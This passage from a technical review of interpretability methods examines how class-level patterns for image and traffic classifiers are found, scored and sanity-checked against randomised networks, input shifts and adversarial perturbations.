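where $f_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values and $n$ is their number. The first term is 4.6 when the network gives the class a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when it gives 90%. The second term makes large patterns expensive, and $\alpha$ sets how expensive. Without it, the search could simply uncover the whole canvas. If the canvas were a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the network would label every mix "tench" and the auditor would learn nothing.

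The search changes only the mask. It leaves the network's weights and the colours of the canvas alone. The derivative of the loss shows which pixels it favours. For a mask value above zero,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = -\frac{\partial \log f_y}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\,(x_{c,i} - x_{n,i}) + \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

The mask value at pixel $i$ grows if moving from the background's colour to the canvas's colour raises the log-probability at a rate above $\alpha/n$. This can happen because the canvas pixel supports the target class or because it covers a background pixel that supports another class, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

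Each step uses only the sign of the derivative, so every mask value moves up or down by the same amount. A pixel that helps a little on nearly every background therefore tends to end up with a higher value than one that helps a lot on a few. This suits a class-level pattern, and it prevents a few extreme values from distorting the result, as they do in an average of unscaled saliency maps.

A threshold then removes all but the highest mask values, so that the pattern, which need not be in one piece, takes up a fixed share of the image. Zhao and colleagues report results for 1, 3, 5 and 10%. For CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, 5% is about 51 pixels. For ImageNet photographs, usually 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 2,500. Pixels that worked in a larger mask are not necessarily the best ones for a small pattern, which may be one reason the smallest patterns do so poorly.

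The canvas limits what the search can find. Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds, including photographs of the target class, photographs of other classes and images that show no object. A photograph of the target class contains real evidence for the class, but only in the form that appears in that photograph. If the fish on the canvas faces left, no pattern from that canvas can contain a fish facing right. On a canvas of a single colour, the search could choose only an outline. To avoid depending on one poor canvas, Zhao and colleagues run the search on five canvases and keep the best pattern. The result is therefore the most effective of five patterns, not a typical one. It may still depend heavily on its canvas, and an auditor has to check for this before interpreting the pattern.

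The search also produces one pattern per class, which is too few for a class that comes in several forms. *Generating Class-wise Visual Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop talk, describes a method that finds a set of representations for each class, but its abstract gives no figures. An auditor using Zhao and colleagues' search could keep all five patterns and compare them. If they show different parts of the object and all work well, the network can predict the class from several kinds of evidence.

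### Predictive power

To score a pattern, Zhao and colleagues paste it onto images of other classes and count how often the network predicts the target class. They then divide by the network's accuracy on real images of that class:

$$\text{predictive power} = \frac{\text{share of other classes' images that become } y}{\text{accuracy on real images of } y}$$

Because of the division, a value of 1 means that the pattern produces the class as reliably as real images of the class do. For a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the mean values were as follows.

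| Share of the image | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| 3% | 0.258 | 0.322 |
| 5% | 0.591 | 0.701 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.936 |

The conclusion depends largely on the chosen pattern size. A reader would conclude from the 1% patterns alone that no small pattern stands for a class, and from the 10% patterns alone that one nearly always does. A pattern that covers 10% of an ImageNet photograph has about 5,000 pixels, enough to show a recognisable animal's head. A network that predicts "tench" when a tench's head is pasted onto a photograph of a car is behaving much as a good classifier should. A pattern that works at 3% is more informative to an auditor, because so little of the object fits into it.

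The low values should also be compared with a baseline. A pattern that only made the network pick one of CIFAR-10's ten classes at random would still give 10% of the images the target label, and its predictive power would be slightly above 0.1. The 0.258 at 3% is less impressive than it looks, although the 0.591 at 5% is far above this level. The network also mislabels some images of other classes as the target class without any pattern. An auditor can measure that rate on the unchanged images and subtract it.

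Dividing by the accuracy causes a more serious problem, as two of the ImageNet classes at 5% illustrate. The last column is the predictive power multiplied by the accuracy, which gives the share of images that changed to the target class.

| Class | Predictive power | Accuracy on real images | Images converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2.385 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Tench | 0.609 | 0.92 | 56% |

The patterns for "chain" and "tench" convert similar shares of images, but the "chain" pattern has almost four times the predictive power. Almost all of this difference comes from the network's poor accuracy on real chains. The highest possible predictive power is one divided by the network's accuracy on the class, so it is 3.85 for "chain" and 1.09 for "tench". Even a perfect pattern for "tench" would score less than half as much as the existing pattern for "chain".

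This also affects the means. The average predictive power of these two classes is 1.50, even though the patterns do no better than real images on average: they convert 59% of the images, and the accuracy on real images is also 59%. Each class has less effect on a mean over 50 classes, but classes that the network recognises badly still raise it. The 0.701 in the first table does not mean that the patterns convert 70% of images, or that they are 70% as effective as real images overall.

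An auditor would want to know that the network misses 74% of real photographs of chains, yet classifies 62% of unrelated photographs as chains once they contain the pattern. Most photographs of chains evidently lack something that the pattern has. They may show the chain too small or in an unusual setting, or the network may respond to a texture that has little to do with chains. Predictive power obscures this difference because it merges the two rates into one number. It's better to report separately the conversion rate, the accuracy, and the error rate without the pattern.

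The scores may also be somewhat too high, because it is unclear whether the images used for scoring were all new to the search. In their main text, Zhao and colleagues write that they score patterns on held-out test images. Their appendix describes scoring on the whole test set, which includes the images that served as backgrounds during the search. If a share $s$ of the scored images took part in the search, the measured rate is

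$$r = s\,r_{\text{search}} + (1 - s)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose, for example, that the search used a fifth of the images, and that the pattern converts 80% of those but only 60% of new ones. The measured rate would be 64%, four points higher than the rate on new images. An error of that size would not change the finding that scores rise steeply between 1 and 10%, but it could matter when comparing two classes or two networks with similar scores. Keeping the best of five canvases adds to the error if the choice relies on the same images. An auditor can avoid both problems by measuring the rate on images that were not used to search for the pattern or choose the canvas.

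### A map from the gradients of many images

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, do not use a canvas. Their "input-agnostic" saliency map $\nu$ is a full-size colour image that the algorithm builds up from the network's gradients. The algorithm needs sample images from the kind of data the network was trained on, but they need not belong to the target class.

The map starts out black. In each step the algorithm draws 128 sample images, subtracts the current map from each of them, and computes the gradient of the loss for the target class with respect to the pixels. This loss falls as the class becomes more probable, so moving an image against its gradient pushes it towards the class. The average of the 128 gradients gives a direction that works for the batch as a whole:

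$$g_k = \frac{1}{128} \sum_{i=1}^{128} \nabla_{I_i} J(I_i, c)$$

Like Adam, a common method for training networks, the algorithm smooths this direction over successive steps and evens out differences in scale between pixels. It then tries both the resulting step and its opposite, and keeps the one that moves the batch further towards the class.

After every step, the algorithm shrinks the map if it has grown too large:

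$$\nu \leftarrow \nu \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nu \rVert_2}\right), \qquad \eta = 30$$

Akhtar and Jalwana introduced this projection because the algorithm could otherwise succeed by making a few influential values very large. In a linear approximation, where the class score changes by $w^T \nu$, the map of length $\eta$ that increases the score most is $\eta\, w / \lVert w \rVert_2$, so each pixel's value is proportional to its influence. A limit on the sum of absolute values would instead concentrate the map on the single most influential pixel. Zhao and colleagues penalize this sum in their search, and their pattern spreads to more pixels only because each mask value is capped at 1.

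The two methods therefore produce different patterns. The search on a canvas completely replaces the background at a few pixels, while the input-agnostic map changes the whole image slightly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a map of length 30 spread over all of them has a typical value of 0.08, or 8% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Universal adversarial perturbations are also small changes to pixel values across the image, optimised to mislead a network on most inputs. The map's effect on the network therefore does not establish that the map shows the evidence in real images.

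Maps built from gradients tend to be noisy, so a second stage cleans them. The algorithm passes the map itself through the network, takes the activations of the convolutional layers, stretches them to the size of the image and scales them to values between 0 and 1. With these values in $\Xi$, it spends 150 steps reducing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(I - \nu, c) + \lambda\, \nu \odot (1 - \Xi)\big], \qquad \lambda = 50$$

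where $\odot$ is multiplication value by value. The second term suppresses the parts of the map to which the layers respond weakly. The algorithm goes through both stages twice, with 650 steps in the first stage each time.

Akhtar and Jalwana stress that the entire signal in the map comes from the network, and that the only outside operation, the stretching, removes unwanted parts. This is an advantage over methods that use a separate image generator, which can add realistic details that do not come from the classifier. However, the second stage removes whatever does not resemble the features in the network's layers. The map looks clean and recognisable partly because of this step, so its appearance is weaker evidence about the network's decisions than it seems.

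They made maps for ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes with two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that they could visually relate the maps to the class names. Repeated runs gave slightly different maps of the same class. This fits the definition of a class-level pattern as a small set, but the maps may also differ because the algorithm stopped at different points of a rugged loss surface. To distinguish between these two explanations, an auditor could check whether the differences correspond to different parts or views of the object.

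For a numerical test, Akhtar and Jalwana introduced the model-score. It adapts the Inception score, a measure for computer-generated images, which is high if a classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. The model-score takes maps made from a source network $s$ and gives them to a target network $t$:

$$M(t \mid s) = \frac{1}{L} \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{cond}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{marg}})\big]\Big)$$

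Here $P_{\text{cond}}$ describes the target network's prediction for one map, $P_{\text{marg}}$ describes its predictions over all the maps, KL measures how much the first differs from the second, and $L$ is the number of classes. If the network confidently assigned each map to its own class, the KL term would equal $\log L$ and the score would be 1. If it made the same prediction for every map, the KL term would be 0 and the score would be $1/L$, or 0.1 with ten classes. With ten maps per class, the scores were as follows:

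| Maps made from | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The two scores of 0.99 come from testing the maps on the same network the algorithm used to make them. Akhtar and Jalwana take these scores as verification that the maps faithfully represent the network's understanding. The scores are weaker evidence than verification, because the algorithm had optimised the maps for this network's output. A high score shows that the optimisation succeeded, but a map full of meaningless but effective noise could also score highly.

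The scores on other networks are more informative. DenseNet-121 can recognise a class from a map made with VGG-16, so the map can't consist entirely of quirks peculiar to VGG-16. The test was fairly easy, though, because the target networks only had to choose among the ten selected classes, not all 1,000. Transfer scores can also mislead an auditor who wants to know what one particular network uses. A map showing a feature that only this network uses would score badly on the others, while a shortcut that every network learns from the same training data would transfer well.

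Anyone reimplementing the method should also check the sign of the map. In the published formulas, the algorithm subtracts the map from the images to push them towards the class, but the model-score is computed by giving the map itself to the network. The formulas do not show where the sign changes.

On a single graphics card from 2020, one map took about 19 minutes for VGG-16 and about 14 minutes for ResNet-50. At that rate, mapping all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 13 days for VGG-16 and ten days for ResNet-50. Mapping a medical network with 14 findings would take less than five hours, so an audit would be practical even with several runs per finding. Akhtar and Jalwana also applied the maps to networks with planted triggers, and traces of the triggers appeared in the maps.

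### Class images that need no examples

Both of these methods test candidate patterns on real images. Simonyan and colleagues instead start from a blank image and adjust it to maximise the class score. Neither their method nor the later "class impressions" that build on it need real images, so they are useful when the training data is private or lost. However, the resulting image may be an extreme that never occurs in practice.

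*Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Tamboli et al., 2020) describes one such extreme. A class impression starts from noise added to an average image, and the optimisation changes all its pixels to raise the class score. Between steps, the image is randomly rotated, scaled and cropped so that the result does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. For the class "Madagascar cat", a kind of lemur, two animals were visible after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. Evidently, it was easier to raise the score by adding another animal than by improving the existing ones.

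Addepalli and colleagues wanted the image to show a single, clearer object. They gave each pixel its own learning rate, based on the gradients it had received so far, so that influential pixels developed faster. After 500 steps, they located the most active circular region and developed the image again from there, inside a circle whose radius grew from 1 to 150 pixels. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made the surroundings fade out. The published images show single objects and look more natural, but Addepalli and colleagues did not test them quantitatively.

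For an audit, the repeated animals may be more useful than the corrected image, because they suggest that the network's score adds up evidence from all over the picture regardless of how many objects there are. The new procedure hides this behaviour, since the single object is a requirement of the method rather than of the network. Addepalli and colleagues also suppress the background, which they treat as a weak feature that many classes share. A method that develops only one connected region could easily leave out a feature such as the metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

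### One mask for a class of network traffic

A search for a class-level pattern does not have to involve pictures. Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, study networks that read the bytes of internet traffic and predict, for instance, whether they come from a chat program or from file sharing. Their method, Traffic-Explainer, learns a mask that says how much each byte matters. For a single traffic sequence, it looks for the mask that best preserves the network's prediction when it weakens all other bytes. For a class, it learns one mask $M$ for all sequences $i$ that the network assigns to class $c$:

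$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; -\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i = c} \log P(c \mid X_i \text{ masked by } M)$$

This minimises the same kind of loss as the search on a canvas, but on different inputs. Zhao and colleagues add a pattern to images of other classes and test whether it is enough to make the network predict the class, whereas Ponraj and colleagues remove material from sequences that already belong to the class and test whether the rest is enough to keep the prediction. Ponraj and colleagues also limit the size differently, by adding a penalty $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert M \rVert_1 - B)$. This penalty is zero while the mask is within a budget $B$ and grows only beyond it, so it does not push the mask to be smaller than the budget allows.

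Averaging over many traffic sequences raises the same alignment problem as averaging over photographs. Ponraj and colleagues avoid it in their implementation by giving the mask 257 entries, one for each possible byte value and one for the filler that pads short sequences. Each entry scores a value regardless of its position, so the same mask can be applied to every sequence. However, it also treats a byte value in an address and the same value in encrypted content as one feature.

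They tested the single-sequence masks and the class masks on the same kinds of traffic, which allows a rare direct measurement of how much accuracy an explanation loses when one pattern is used for a whole class. The table gives the results for the top 5% of bytes. VPN traffic runs through a virtual private network, and non-Tor traffic does not pass through the anonymity network Tor.

| | VPN, one mask per sequence | VPN, one mask per class | Non-Tor, one mask per sequence | Non-Tor, one mask per class |
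|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that stay the same with only these bytes | 97.5% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Predictions that change without these bytes | 82.8% | 68.2% | 71.1% | 29.3% |

The class masks do well when the network receives only the selected bytes, especially for VPN traffic. They do much worse when it receives everything except those bytes. For non-Tor traffic, removing the bytes that the class mask ranks highest leaves about 71% of the predictions unchanged. The bytes in the class mask are usually sufficient for the prediction, but the network can often use other evidence, which varies from one sequence to the next. An auditor who read only the first row might therefore think that the class mask listed everything the network relied on.

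Small masks perform even worse for a whole class. With 1% of the bytes, the class mask preserves 45.6% of the predictions for non-Tor traffic, while 1% of randomly chosen bytes preserves 43.6% in the single-sequence test. The network presumably tends to predict a common class when it has very little input, so a figure in the forties is meaningless without the random baseline. With 5% of the bytes, the class mask preserves 81.2%, compared with 42.4% for the random baseline. Class masks that Ponraj and colleagues built from gradients preserve only 58.5% at this size.

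In another experiment, Ponraj and colleagues used a test closer to that of Zhao and colleagues. Using networks that predict the country in which traffic originated, they swapped the top 10% of bytes for one country with those for another. The predictions tended to switch to the country that had supplied the bytes. This also happened with two other classifiers that had not been used to find the bytes. They conclude that the bytes are causal features of a country's traffic.

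The swap shows that the bytes influence all three classifiers, but not that they characterise the countries. The data came from the most popular phone apps in the United States, China and India, and some came from different app stores. Bytes that identify a popular Chinese app would pass the test just as well as bytes that reflect China's network infrastructure. Agreement between the classifiers does not rule this out, because all three could have learned the same shortcut.

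### Vision transformers and larger models

For their classifier, Ponraj and colleagues mainly used a small transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can directly influence every other part. Vision transformers apply this design to image patches and have become a standard alternative to convolutional networks. Apparently no one has published a repeat of the search by Zhao and colleagues, or of the input-agnostic map, on a vision transformer. The search on a canvas should work without changes, since it needs only the derivatives of the class probability with respect to the pixels. The input-agnostic map would need a different second stage, because the existing one relies on the activations of convolutional layers.

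Class images of the kind that Simonyan and colleagues introduced do exist for vision transformers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents some for two designs, ViT and FlexViT. It uses a method called MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the level found in natural images and optimises only how the frequencies line up. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) covers a wider range of transformers but concentrates on features inside the network rather than on classes.

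*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with three convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi optimised an image for each class over 1,000 steps, adjusting its frequencies as well as its pixels. The images for all four networks showed red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to how transformers combine information from the whole image.

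Another explanation is that the method suits convolutional networks better. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO and a similar older method produced repetitive patterns that were hard to interpret, both for a convolutional network and for the large transformer ViT-L-32. Their own method produced much clearer images for the same transformer. The diffuse look therefore depends at least partly on the method, so an auditor cannot take it as evidence that the network has no definite representation of the class.

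VITAL optimises an image to match real images of the class rather than to maximise the class score. It records how strongly each feature in several layers responds to randomly chosen real images, then adjusts the new image until its features respond with a similar distribution of strengths. This matching discourages repetition that real images don't contain, since four copies of an animal would produce too many strong responses. Generating one image takes about 40 seconds, including processing the real images, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

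VITAL's clearer images can mislead an audit, because a feature can respond strongly to most images of a class without affecting the prediction. Grass may activate some features in nearly every photograph of a cow, and the basic form of VITAL would reproduce the grass whether or not the network uses it as evidence for "cow". Görgün and colleagues address this, mainly for units inside the network, by using layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each response by its relevance to the target. This weighting seems essential for a class-level pattern. Without it, the image shows the features that the class typically activates, which an auditor could mistake for the features that decide the prediction.

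## Checking that the pattern reflects the network

A class-level pattern can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network. An average of saliency maps may show little more than the average input, and a search may return a pattern that causes wrong predictions without resembling anything in real images of the class. Before comparing a pattern with the expected evidence, an auditor should check that it changes when the network changes, and then that it stays the same when only things that shouldn't matter change. Researchers developed most of these checks for saliency maps of single inputs, so they need some adaptation for a whole class.

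### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced all of a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the saliency maps as they went. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network can only have memorised the labels, because the images no longer predict them. If a method gives the same maps for the trained and randomised networks, or for networks trained on true and shuffled labels, the maps cannot show what a network has learned.

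Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, gave almost the same maps. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed roughly the same. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

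The outline remains because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the input still dominated the product. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that this multiplication makes maps look similar whatever the network's weights are (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021).

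Averaging over a class does not solve this problem. Suppose the gradients $g$ are mere noise, with the same spread at every pixel. The average absolute value of gradient times input at pixel $i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |x_{k,i}|\,|g_{k,i}| \;\approx\; \overline{|g|}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|x_{k,i}|$$

The right-hand side is the average image of the class, multiplied by a constant. For chest X-rays, an untrained network could therefore produce a pattern showing a recognisable chest, which an auditor might well mistake for a sensible explanation. The signed average would tend towards zero, so the auditor should also run the test on signed values.

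When a pattern comes from a search, it is better to compare the masks before the threshold is applied. The search by Zhao and colleagues always keeps a fixed share of the canvas, so it returns a pattern even for a network that has learned nothing, and the colours of the canvas can make two patterns look alike for reasons unrelated to the network. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test with random weights, but two related methods have responded to one as they should. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), masks learned for single images became less similar to those from the trained network as more layers were randomised. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters a photograph to strengthen a chosen class. With random upper layers, the alterations drifted towards seemingly random targets, and with more random layers they stopped because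 the penalty on changes outweighed everything else. A mask search might likewise end with a nearly empty mask, which the threshold would hide.

The label test can also be used for class-level patterns. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that researchers have reported the test only for saliency maps, but that it works for any explanation whose similarity can be measured. For patterns found by a search, it is more useful to measure the share of other classes' images that the pattern converts. A network that has memorised random labels has no shared evidence for a class, so this share shows how many images optimisation can convert without such evidence. Predictive power would be misleading here because it divides the conversion rate by the network's accuracy. The memorising network's accuracy is about 10% on CIFAR-10, so a conversion rate of 30% would give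 a score of 3.

### How much change to expect

A pattern that changes more does not necessarily reflect the network better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that a method can score well by producing noise. A common similarity measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), depends on how two maps vary together within small patches. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so SSIM rates them as dissimilar and the method gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their good results.

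The other reason is that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't use it, and a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so the explanation should have stayed similar too, as it did.

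They also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the weight test, does better than plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that blurs each map's highest-ranked regions and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that highlights prominent objects will often show what matters in a photograph. However, it would probably look much the same whether or not a pneumonia network relied on the metal token, so it is of little use in an audit. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the choice of tasks also confounded the original results. For example, any map that depends on the input will highlight a centred digit on a black background.

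Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, repaired the weight test in several ways. They randomise the weights from the input upwards, or all at once. To reduce noise, they average the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing. This averaging made gradient-based maps considerably more similar to their randomised versions, and on one network it reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the SSIM scale. Averaging over the examples of a class probably has a similar effect, so a class-level pattern may change less under randomisation than the individual maps do, without being any less faithful. A second version of the test uses the entropy of the maps' values, instead of a similarity measure, to check whether the maps become more disordered.

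*Playing the network backward* (2026) adopts some of these repairs, comparing the ranking of pixels instead of using SSIM. But its "full" randomisation of a vision transformer keeps several trained parts, including the weights that determine which image patches attend to which. An auditor who uses existing software for this test should check which parts of the network it randomises.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, compares the maps of a trained network with those of random networks, and uses the similarity among the random networks' maps as a baseline. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained network's maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to one another, and the result held for other forecasts. Without this baseline, a moderate correlation between trained and random maps is hard to interpret, because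 the input and the architecture alone produce some similarity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. The auditor chooses a number $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, computes it for the real network, and repeats the whole procedure on $B$ randomised networks:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}$$

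If none of 20 randomised networks reaches the real value, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, $p$ is 0.095. For a pattern found by search, $T$ could be the increase in the share of images assigned to the class when the pattern is added. $T$ has to measure the increase because an untrained network may give nearly every image the same label even without the pattern.

Beating chance is often too weak a test of whether a pattern reflects the network. In one of the paper's experiments, small classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the internal values of BERT, a language model. They did much better than chance at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used the internal values of 100 randomised versions of BERT.

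*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests by Adebayo and colleagues necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Passing the tests establishes that a pattern depends on the network, but not that it shows the right part of what the network does.

### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, do the opposite: they change the inputs and the network together so that its behaviour stays exactly the same. They add the same vector $v$ to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum:

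$$w^T(x + v) + (b - w^T v) = w^T x + b$$

Both networks compute the same values from the first layer onwards. They give the same output for every image and have the same gradients, so any difference between their saliency maps comes from the method. Such shifts also occur in practice, for instance when one program stores pixel values from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 0. Kindermans and colleagues used this shift on handwritten digits.

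Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient times input and the basic form of LRP failed. With a constant shift, integrated gradients passed if the baseline was a black image, which moves with the data, but failed if it was a fixed vector of zeros. The black baseline also failed when the shift was an image of a chequered box. Another shift was calculated to make gradient times input produce the image of a cat. The digit remained visible in the shifted image and the network classified it as before, but several methods, including integrated gradients with either baseline, showed a cat as the explanation.

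Averaging does not remove the error, because the shift is the same in every example. For gradient times input, the class-level pattern becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k + v)\odot g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k \odot g_k + v \odot \bar{g}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient. An average over a thousand images would contain the cat as clearly as its average gradient allowed.

The search on a canvas passes this test by construction. If the canvas $x_c$ and the background $x_n$ both shift by $v$, the mix shifts by $v$ as well:

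$$m * (x_c + v) + (1-m) * (x_n + v) = \tilde{x} + v$$

The adjusted network treats this exactly as the old one treated $\tilde{x}$, so the search finds the same mask. This would not hold for a search that hides pixels by multiplying them by zero, since zero stands for a different colour after the shift. The input-agnostic map of Akhtar and Jalwana could also fail in its second stage, which runs the map itself through the network. The map is a difference between images, so it doesn't shift with them, but the network's biases still change.

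Kindermans and colleagues point out that normalising the data first would have prevented many of these failures, though it would not work for every possible transformation. The test needs no training and quickly shows an auditor whether a pattern depends on an arbitrary choice of pixel encoding.

### Following the pattern through training

A partly trained network is a less extreme and more realistic comparison than a random one, because it has learned something, and its test accuracy shows roughly how much. Zhao and colleagues ran their search on a ResNet-50 at five points during its training on CIFAR-10.

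| Training epoch | Test accuracy | What the patterns show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.46% | Horizontal and vertical strokes |
| 5 | 52.43% | Strokes that begin to connect |
| 10 | 69.26% | Simple object shapes |
| 50 | 79.12% | Finer shapes |
| 100 | 94.24% | Finer shapes |

This is good evidence that the patterns depend on the network's weights. If the shapes came from the canvas, they should have been there at epoch 3. But the patterns were described by eye, without a baseline like the one used for the weather networks. Two networks trained to the same epoch from different random starting points might produce patterns that differ just as much.

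Zhao and colleagues also compared networks that had learned different things from the same images. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, which makes the network less sensitive to such changes. Earlier researchers had used adversarially trained networks to make two modified versions of CIFAR-10. The "robust" version contains only features that an adversarially trained network uses. The "non-robust" version contains only features that an ordinary network uses but that tiny pixel changes can reverse.

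For a network trained on the non-robust images, the patterns were mostly background noise. Training on the robust images removed background noise, for example around the airplane, but the deer lost its entire body. Adversarial training on the original images gave clear, simplified shapes in densely connected regions. These results are roughly as expected, and the test is valuable because an auditor rarely knows so well what a network could have learned. The result for the non-robust images is the weakest, because a failed search would also produce noise and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many images these patterns converted.

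The finding about adversarial training has independent support. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the saliency maps of such networks were sparser and followed the contours of objects. They checked this without maps by redrawing test images in the style of other pictures, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the shapes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary network still recognised 7.25% of the images it had classified correctly before, while adversarially trained networks recognised between 15% and 21%. Lower accuracy does not explain the difference, because an ordinary network whose training was stopped early, at an accuracy similar to theirs, recognised 7.16%.

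### Changing the canvas and the examples

A pattern should also not depend on choices unrelated to the network. Zhao and colleagues searched for patterns on five canvases for each of several classes, using photographs of the target class that the network had classified correctly with great confidence. The table gives the predictive power of 5% patterns on CIFAR-10.

| Class | Worst canvas | Mean of five | Best canvas |
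|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.392 | 0.598 | 0.745 |
| Bird | 0.220 | 0.514 | 0.665 |
| Deer | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.698 |
| Frog | 0.135 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| Ship | 0.262 | 0.444 | 0.589 |

For "bird" and "frog", the best canvas gives about three times the score of the worst. The network's confidence in a photograph does not show whether it will make a good canvas, since the worst canvas for "frog" was the photograph with the highest confidence. The last column gives the scores that Zhao and colleagues publish for each class. These average 0.62 over the five classes, compared with 0.49 for an average canvas. On ImageNet, the range was much wider for "hook" (0.511 to 1.271) than for "slot" (0.590 to 0.713).

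The patterns looked similar across canvases on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network has learned more than one pattern for a class, which is plausible for such varied photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which this is certainly true. Two internal units both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit alone fully explains the network's behaviour, and the two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. A report should therefore say that either unit is enough. This is a further reason to keep the patterns from all five canvases.

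The patterns may also differ because each mainly reflects its canvas. The auditor can test this by using the mask found on one canvas to cut pixels from another. If the pattern still works, the arrangement of the pixels matters, and if not, the effect depended on the colours and textures of the first photograph. Cutting the same number of pixels at random from the same canvas gives a baseline.

The choice of background images seems to matter less. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of the CIFAR-10 test set that supplied the backgrounds from 20% to 100%. The patterns for "airplane" and "deer" remained fairly consistent, as did the mean score, so they consider 20% sufficient. This test is lenient, because the full set includes every smaller one and was used to score every pattern. A better check would be to run the search on two separate halves of the images and compare the resulting patterns.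 The auditor can also check an average of saliency maps by splitting the examples in two and comparing the averages.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a pattern reflects the network. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sets out four requirements for reliable explanations and shows that a fixed list of random numbers meets three of them. The list is stable because it doesn't depend on the input or the network. A pattern's stability is therefore informative only if the pattern has already been shown to change when the network is different.

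One can also combine the two kinds of check. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes that an explanation's spread should increase as the network's weights become random, and should be higher for a network trained on shuffled labels. In a search, patterns from different canvases should therefore agree more for the trained network than for a random one. If they agree equally for both, something other than training makes them similar.

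### Evidence or weakness

A pattern can pass every test so far and still give the auditor no information about real images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016) found that adding the same barely visible change to the pixel values of different images makes a network misclassify most of them. If such a perturbation is optimised towards a chosen class, it resembles a class-level pattern in that it depends on the network and works on images it was not made for. Zhao and colleagues compared such perturbations with their own patterns. The perturbation strength is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255.

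| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, strength 8 | 0.621 | 0.607 |
| Universal perturbation, strength 16 | 0.967 | 0.683 |
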